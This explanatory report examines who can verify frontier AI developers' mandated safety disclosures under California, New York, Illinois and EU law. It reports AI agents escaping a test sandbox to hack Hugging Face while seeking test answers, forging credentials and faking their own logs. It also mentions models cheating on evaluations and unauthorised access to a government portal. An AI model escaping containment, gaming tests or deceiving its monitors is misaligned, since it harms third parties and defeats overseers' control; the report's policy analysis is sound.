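# Who can verify AI developers' mandated safety disclosures: auditors, investors, lenders and other third parties

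## What developers must disclose, and what checking it requires

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable and expensive artificial intelligence models. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report on the risks of the models they release, and notify an authority of serious incidents. A document required by one of these laws is a mandated safety disclosure.

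The developer writes these documents about itself. It runs or commissions the tests, chooses which results to summarize and decides, at least at first, whether an event counts as an incident. Misreporting includes disclosures that are false, misleading through omission, late or missing, and people outside the company may never notice it. Verification means checking a disclosure against evidence that the developer did not select. Regulators can do some of this, and in principle so can customers, auditors, outside evaluators, shareholders, lenders and insurers. How much any of them can verify depends on what the laws require the developer to document and who may read it.

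### The four regimes

California was the first state to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out that bill's annual third-party audits, 72-hour window for incident reports and penalties set as a percentage of computing cost. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then rewrote that state's RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, uses most of the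 same wording.

In all three states a large developer must publish a safety framework (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework") covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far third parties took part. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, notes that the framework's commitments bind the developer, which faces a fine for breaking them.

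The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. It applies regardless of a developer's revenue. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so according to Kodama and Chen it must show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's.

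The disclosure duties start on different dates. SB 53's start date is January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The codified New York statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives January 1, 2027. In the EU, the duties apply from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act sets the ceiling on EU fines.

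| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models at or above 10^25 operations in the EU; no revenue floor |
| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
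| Filed only with an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally quarterly | Same | Same | Full model reports; serious-incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance; developer keeps the original five years | Same | Same | AI Office receives model reports unredacted, unless national security law forbids it; public summaries omit sensitive matter |
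| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |

Law-firm summaries do not always match the statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists Illinois's transparency reports and incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028. The Act delays only the framework and the audit until then, so the other duties begin when it takes effect in January 2027. In 2027, a large developer must therefore summarize assessments made under a framework that California requires but Illinois does not yet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with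 California* puts New York's penalties at no more than $1 million per violation, while the New York State Senate's text allows $3 million for every violation after the first.

New York and Illinois also require an ownership statement, which California does not. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and the agency may charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or a false one remains uncorrected.

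### What counts as a critical safety incident

The state laws do not require a report of everything that goes wrong. They require a report of a "critical safety incident", and the three statutes define it in the same way. Any one of these four events qualifies:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
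2. Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

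"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

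These thresholds exclude a good deal that most people would call serious. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The theft is not an incident of the weight-theft kind in any of the three states, because no death or injury followed. Under the EU Code the same theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer owes the AI Office a report within five days of learning that its model was involved. An investigator who discovered the theft and then discovered that California had received no report would not have caught a violation. (California's separate chapter on whistleblowers does count property damage from stolen weights, but it uses the term to settle which employees get special protection.)

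The deception clause is the only one of the four that does not require actual harm, and it leaves the most to the developer's judgment. A company might concede that its model disabled a monitor and lied about it, but maintain that the episode did not demonstrate *materially increased* catastrophic risk. The transcripts and logs that would settle the matter are stored on the company's own servers.

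Under SB 53, a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, and the New York and Illinois laws have the same clause. If the discovery of a hidden security failure cut a developer's market value by $50 billion, that loss would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

The deadlines differ in both length and trigger. In California the developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. In New York and Illinois the 72 hours can run from when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This second trigger is easier to check because someone with access to internal messages can establish when staff had the facts. Under California's wording, a company may argue for weeks about when it "discovered" what those facts meant.

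The reports also differ in how detailed they must be. The California Legislature requires the date, a short and plain statement of the event, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU Code calls for the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the company's response, and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and any failed safeguards. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A longer account contains more claims that can be checked against other evidence.

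### False statements, and who may sue over them

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. On its face, the ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as mandated documents such as transparency reports.

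The ban has one exception, for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim that a glance at the test results would have refuted is acting in good faith, but her statement is probably not reasonable. The exception still makes much misreporting hard to punish, because evaluating AI models involves judgment, and a company can often find a reading of ambiguous results that made its statement reasonable at the time. A checker therefore has to show what the company knew as well as that the statement was wrong. New York and Illinois have the same ban with the same exception.

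Private parties cannot collect the penalties. In California, only the attorney general can sue to recover the civil penalty, and New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to their attorneys general. The New York and Illinois acts expressly state that they create no private right of action. California's SB 53 lacks that statement, reserves only the penalty to the attorney general, and preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A private plaintiff might therefore argue that a violation supports a suit under some other statute, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument for enforcement. The clearest private claim in SB 53 belongs to employees, who can sue over retaliation and may recover attorney's fees if they win.

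The penalty clauses in all three states have another gap because they name only large frontier developers. Frontier developers below the $500 million line must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk.

### What outsiders cannot read

Anyone can read developers' frameworks and transparency reports online, but not their incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use. In California, developers send both to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts these documents, along with reports from employees, from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists, customers and shareholders have no right to a copy. New York has a similar exemption, and Illinois's also covers unredacted audit reports and any auditors' working papers that the state receives.

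Amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Outsiders already have the least information about internal use, because they can't test these models as they can released ones.

The Legislature justified keeping these reports secret by finding that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, a report on how a model evaded its monitoring could serve as instructions for doing it again. This is a good reason to withhold technical detail, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a named company filed a report on a certain date, which the exemption also covers.

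The public can hope for a yearly summary of incidents. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent begins in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If the report showed no incidents for a year in which a newspaper had documented one that plainly met the definition, a reader could infer that somebody had failed to file. A figure above zero would be much weaker evidence about whether developers had filed, because the office may also review reports from members of the public, and an anonymized total need not reveal who submitted each report.

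Even the public documents may be incomplete, because developers can redact them. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts part of a framework or transparency report must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the original for five years. The law does not provide for anyone outside the company to check the justification when the document is published.

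### Four things to verify

People who ask whether a disclosure "checks out" may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers call for quite different evidence.

*Existence* is whether the document is there, on time and with the required parts. For a public document, a reader can check this by comparing the date of the transparency report with the model's release date and confirming that the report covers the statutory topics. Yet an outsider may not know whether a document was due, because coverage depends on how much computing power was used in training, and a developer need not publish that number. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered when it recommends updates to the definitions. For confidential filings, outsiders cannot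 check even existence.

*Truth* is whether the document's statements are correct. If a transparency report places a model below the developer's threshold for help with biological weapons, the checker needs the test results, and preferably access to the model to rerun the tests. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to supply their summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". This makes claims easier to compare across models and over time, but it doesn't show whether the underlying numbers are right.

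*Completeness* means that the document includes everything that belongs in it. A report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one alarming test. To establish that nothing is missing, a checker has to search records that the developer did not hand over for the check, such as the full list of evaluation runs, the internal incident tracker or the security team's messages. If the company never reported an incident, there is no report to examine, so the checker has to find evidence elsewhere.

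*Conduct* is whether the company does what its framework describes. A framework may promise, for example, that no model goes into extensive internal use before a safety review. Only records of the decisions, or people who were present, can show whether the review took place and whether anyone could have stopped the launch. Because frameworks are binding, a cautious legal department will prefer vague promises, which are harder to break and harder to prove broken. New York discourages this slightly by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California asks how it "approaches" each one.

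Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Someone still has to find out whether the developer has done any of these things.

### What a checker needs

Anyone checking a disclosure needs access to evidence that the developer did not select. Published documents are rarely enough, since they contain the claims being checked. Depending on the claim, the checker might need test logs, incident records, staff interviews or use of the model without its public safeguards.

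Checking a disclosure also requires the expertise to tell a properly run evaluation from one that made the model look weaker than it is. A bank's loan officer would not be able to do this even with access to the evaluation logs.

The checker must have a reason to report honestly, even when the finding is unwelcome. Whoever pays the checker, renews its contract or controls its future access can weaken that reason without asking for a false result. A competitor has the opposite bias and may exaggerate the developer's problems.

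Last, a finding must have consequences for the developer. A checker might refuse to sign an opinion, withdraw money, sue, or pass evidence to an authority that can impose a fine. A finding without consequences may still inform people, but it gives the developer little reason to report truthfully next time.

Strength in one of these does not make up for the absence of another. A newspaper has a strong incentive to publish and can seriously damage a developer's reputation, but it usually sees only what someone leaks. An employee on the evaluation team has ample access and competence but risks their career by using them. State attorneys general can seek the fine, but most of what they receive under these statutes without asking is the developers' own paperwork.

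### When misreporting pays

The size of the consequence matters, and a simple condition from the economics of law enforcement shows how much. For a developer that weighs only costs and benefits, a penalty deters misreporting when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the developer is caught and made to pay, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what it gains by misreporting. Dividing by *F* gives the lowest chance of detection that deters: *p* must be greater than *G*/*F*.

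For a developer right at the threshold, with $500 million in annual revenue, a new model worth a tenth of its sales would bring in $50 million a year, or about $960,000 a week. If honestly reporting an alarming test result would delay the model's release by one week, omitting the result would gain the developer a week's revenue from the model. The table compares this gain with the maximum penalties. It uses 3% of turnover for the EU penalty, since the €15 million alternative is of the same order for a company of this size.

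| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Equivalent in sales | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | 0.2% | about 17.5 hours | 96% |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | about 2.2 days | 32% |
| EU: $15 million | 3% | about 11 days | 6.4% |

California's maximum fine of $1 million deters this omission only if the company is almost certain to be caught. If the company gains more than $1 million, a single maximum fine would not be enough even if detection were certain. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine deters only gains below $100,000, which this developer takes in every hour and three-quarters. Its $500 million in revenue is the bottom of the covered range. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's 3% is $600 million.

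Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. To keep the expected penalty the same, the chance of detection would have to rise tenfold, which is impossible if it was above 10% before the cut.

The example is crude, and it errs in both directions. Revenue is not profit, and some sales lost to a week's delay would come later, so the true gain may be smaller. But the fines are maximums, with the actual amount depending on the severity of the violation, and *p* must include the chance of proving the case after detection. If an omission has a 50% chance of coming to light and the attorney general has a 40% chance of overcoming a good-faith defense, *p* is 20%, and a $1 million maximum deters gains of up to $200,000.

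Penalties also depend heavily on how a court counts violations, which the statutes do not specify. One omission repeated in ten documents might be one violation or ten. Ten violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million in California and up to $28 million in New York, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. One false statement about a model available nationwide could also breach all three state laws.

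A developer can also lose more than the fine. A customer may cancel a contract, an investor may sue, or a lender may charge more, and for a company with billions in revenue any of these could easily cost more than a state penalty. Private checkers can raise *p* by finding out what the developer left out, and some can also add a cost to *F* that no safety statute imposes.

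## Checking from outside: affected companies, employees, watchdogs, ratings and incident databases

People with no access to a developer can still catch some misreporting, most easily by comparing the company's safety framework with its transparency report, which SB 53 lets it publish inside a longer "system card". If the framework calls for a safeguard at a danger threshold, and the report places the model at that threshold without mentioning the safeguard, either the developer has broken its commitment or the report is incomplete.

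### Comparing a report with its framework

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project used this kind of comparison to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI for the first time treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

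OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the system card, where it had explained that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule it out, especially since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

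The parties disagree about what a sentence in the framework means and about what a model can do. A court can settle the meaning by reading the framework, but it can't determine what the model can do without the proxy results and the record of the advisory group's judgment, both of which OpenAI holds.

The claim that OpenAI's wording was ambiguous may also help it less than it seems. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements, but it does not apply to the separate penalty for failing to comply with one's own framework. OpenAI would therefore need a court to accept its reading, and sincerity alone might not be enough. The explanation in the system card would create another problem if it changed what the framework required, because a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

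Only the attorney general's office can sue for the penalty. It would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the complaint has become public.

A win for the watchdog could discourage developers from classifying their models cautiously. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, and that the company described its approach as precautionary. If a cautious classification brings legal duties that a developer isn't ready to meet, the next developer may wait for proof before it calls a model dangerous.

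### Safety ratings

Safety raters apply this kind of reading to many companies at once. They write a list of good practices, look for each one in the companies' documents and turn the results into a score. These ratings are unrelated to credit ratings, which grade a borrower's ability to repay.

The most detailed example is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company's overall score is the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria.

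Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
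| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The scores are low partly because of the criteria. These follow an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the scoring, and they ask a young industry for what nuclear operators developed over decades. But the peer ceiling avoids that objection, because it uses only commitments that at least one AI company has already made.

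A high score is still not evidence that a disclosure is true. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company that promised an internal audit but never did one would outscore a company that audited itself every month without documenting it.

Ratings can nevertheless make later checks easier. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major decisions such as pausing development, and nobody can show that a company broke a commitment worded that way. Raters mark such language down, which gives companies some reason to write precisely despite the legal incentive to be vague, although a low mark harms a company far less than a lawsuit would. Raters who score successive versions can also notice when a company quietly drops a commitment.

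The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is broader. Stelling and colleagues describe it as covering 33 indicators in six domains, many of them outside the frameworks. In the 2025 editions, outside experts assigned letter grades using public information and companies' answers to a survey. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the latest edition covers nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Anyone can confirm a finding like that by comparing old and new documents. But survey answers about what happens inside a company are the developer's own statements, and the graders have no records to check them against.

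### Testing released models

Outsiders can check a developer's disclosures by testing the model. If a developer states in a transparency report that its model is below some level of ability, and a university laboratory gets the model to perform above that level, the laboratory has evidence against the report that doesn't depend on the developer's word. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in 2026 that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Those results would be hard to reconcile with a developer's claim that its model reliably follows instructions.

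But outside tests are much better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because the developer's safeguards may hide the ability from the tester. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into such safeguards in July 2026 when it tried to use commercial models to analyze an attack on its own servers. The providers' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

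Safeguards also change how often bad behavior appears. After that attack, OpenAI tested how readily its model would compromise computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. Suppose a behavior occurs in a fraction *q* of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

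1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs (*q* = 1%), a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior. If the production setup cuts *q* to 0.01%, the tester needs about 30,000 runs. A small laboratory could easily test the public product, find nothing and publish a reassuring result about a model that misbehaves regularly inside the company.

Outsiders can't test a model that the developer never releases. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release.

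### When the harmed company finds out

Sometimes an outside company learns of a failure because the failure harmed it. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the test's answers. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

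| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | | Around this date, a team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | | Staff investigate an alert, trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software server |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise part of its production systems | |
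| July 16 | Discloses the attack, without knowing which model was behind it | |
| July 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity; staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI found | Connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
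| July 21 | | Discloses its agents' role |

Hugging Face published details of the breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack and five days before OpenAI published. During those four days, the public had an accurate account from the only party that knew about the breach. OpenAI couldn't have disclosed its role on July 16 because it didn't yet know its agents were involved.

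Hugging Face had good evidence. It recovered a log of more than 17,000 events, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used to store files. OpenAI called before Hugging Face had identified it, so it is unclear whether those clues alone would have been enough.

No victim could have seen what happened inside OpenAI in May and June. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but did not mention the earlier alerts. OpenAI first disclosed them on August 26 in its technical report, where it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios covered the alerts in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

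A victim can expose a violation only if it notices the harm, traces it to the developer and is willing to talk. If each step has a 50% chance, all three happen 12.5% of the time. California's $1 million maximum fine would then deter only violations that gain the developer less than $125,000, even if proof is certain. Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with its own security team and AI tools. A small business with a hijacked account might never notice.

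A victim may also have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face privileged access to its cybersecurity models and published a warm quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. He still called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI's technical report names some of the other companies involved, including Modal, whose platform hosted an application that the agents exploited. But it refers to the service whose customer account the agents used for storage only as "Organization 1", so journalists can't ask that company whether OpenAI's description is correct.

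OpenAI knew before the Australian government did that one of its systems had gained access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The system gained access in June 2026. OpenAI knew by August and told the government in September. At least a month passed before OpenAI knew, and the company then took between a day and almost two months to tell the government. During that second period, OpenAI could choose whether to report the access. From the months alone, we can't tell whether the company would have met a deadline like California's, which gives 15 days from discovery.

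### Did OpenAI owe California a report?

The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the sort of event that incident reporting exists for. SB 53 required OpenAI to report it only if it fell into one of the law's four categories of critical safety incident.

Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and for loss of control. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but this incident fell far short of the statute's thresholds for casualties or property damage. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

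This leaves the deception category, which has several elements.

*Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring.* The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but in July, when Arnold and Llerena examined the question in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later evidence is stronger. OpenAI found that they had forged administrator credentials, and METR's outside investigation found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving people than forging credentials is, because people read the logs, while a server checks the credentials.

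*Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.* The law excludes only deceptive behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit, which is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment. Arnold and Llerena also think this element is arguably met.

The hardest element to satisfy is "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions, and that an attack with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. However, the clause requires increased risk, not actual harm. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI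 itself called the incident unprecedented and a critical shift in the security landscape.

OpenAI was not clearly required to report the incident. The August evidence makes the argument for a duty to report stronger than it seemed in July, but a court would still have to decide how much extra risk counts as "material", and no court has interpreted the phrase. If the duty did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the deadline was August 4.

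California's emergency office agreed with the company. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI published its technical report sixteen days later, and there is no sign that the office has reconsidered. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the incident under public-nuisance law, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

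Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has materially grown, without the details an incident report is supposed to supply. The developer has those details, so in practice it decides whether it must share them.

By late August OpenAI wanted a broader rule too. It asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to count conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Hugging Face intrusion would plainly have met that test.

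### Press reporting

Journalists can reveal incidents that neither the developer nor the victim has disclosed. In September, Mission Local described a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had written on July 28 that its review had so far found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack. The German incident doesn't necessarily contradict that statement, since hijacking one website may well be less severe, but the statement didn't disclose it.

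Reporters can also find out when a company knew something, if insiders talk to them. On July 24, Reuters cited sources who said that OpenAI had failed to notice its agent's hacking for a week. Officials who read such reports can sometimes compel a company to answer, which journalists can't do. Attorneys general from several states cited the Reuters report in an August 4 letter to OpenAI, where they complained that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

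Checking by reporters depends on luck and on sources. Reporters rarely see complete records, and an anonymous source may know only part of the story or have a grudge. Detailed company documents make checking easier. After OpenAI published its technical report, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) could cover both the report's findings and what the company still hadn't disclosed.

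### Incident databases

Most public incident databases are compiled from press reports. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public and groups articles about the same event under one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news coverage. Researchers can search both, but the operators can't inspect a developer's internal tracker to see which incidents are missing from the public record.

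This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. If one developer has ten incidents and publicizes eight, while another has forty and lets four slip out, a database would list twice as many for the first company, even though it had a quarter as many and was far more honest about them. KQED made a similar point in July 2026, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had broken out of containment. It said the other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. Meta disclosed one within weeks.

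California also runs something like a confidential incident database. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. The form must also explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is hard for an outsider. On July 16, for example, Hugging Face could have described the attack in detail, but not whose model had carried it out or whether that model had deceived its developer.

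In principle, comparing two incomplete lists of incidents gives an estimate of how many are missing from both. If one list has *a* incidents, the other has *b*, and *m* appear on both, a standard estimate of the true total is *a* × *b* / *m*. With 12 incidents in a public database, 10 in the state's files and 6 in both, the estimate is 20. The two lists together contain 16 different incidents, so about four would be missing from both. Outsiders can't do this calculation with California's data, because the state will publish only anonymized totals, which don't let them match entries. Matching entries wouldn't be enough, because the method also assumes that the lists are independent. A newspaper story may well prompt a developer to file a report, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate of missing incidents too low.

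### Employees who report

Employees can supply inside information that none of these outsiders has. Someone on OpenAI's on-call staff knew on June 27 that agents were using a software server as a message board, more than three weeks before the public did. Employees can also say that a report leaves out a test or that a promised review never took place.

California gives special protection to employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). The statute's definition of these "covered employees" also includes those responsible for managing or addressing that risk. A security engineer who responds to alerts probably qualifies. A researcher on another project who happens to see the message board probably doesn't, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government.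 Amendments removed the bill's protection for contractors, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Outside testers on contract are therefore not covered, even though they may see a model before almost anyone else.

The protection also depends on who receives the information. Under the text the California Legislature passed, a covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The list doesn't include journalists, watchdog groups, customers or investors, so an employee fired for taking a misleading transparency report to the Midas Project can't rely on this chapter.

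Large developers must also maintain a channel for anonymous internal reports, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Both the California and Illinois laws contain these duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as an Illinois improvement on California's law. Illinois adds access to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline when its rules start in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labor law.

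The state mostly keeps employees' reports confidential, as it does developers' incident reports. The attorney general may share employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 must publish anonymized, aggregated information about employees' reports each year. Confidentiality protects the employee, but it also prevents outside checkers from learning of a report unless an investigation becomes public.

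California's AI law protects whistleblowers from retaliation but doesn't pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers under a program Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The program applies when someone voluntarily gives the agency original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, so if the SEC collected $20 million, the whistleblower would receive between $2 million and $6 million.

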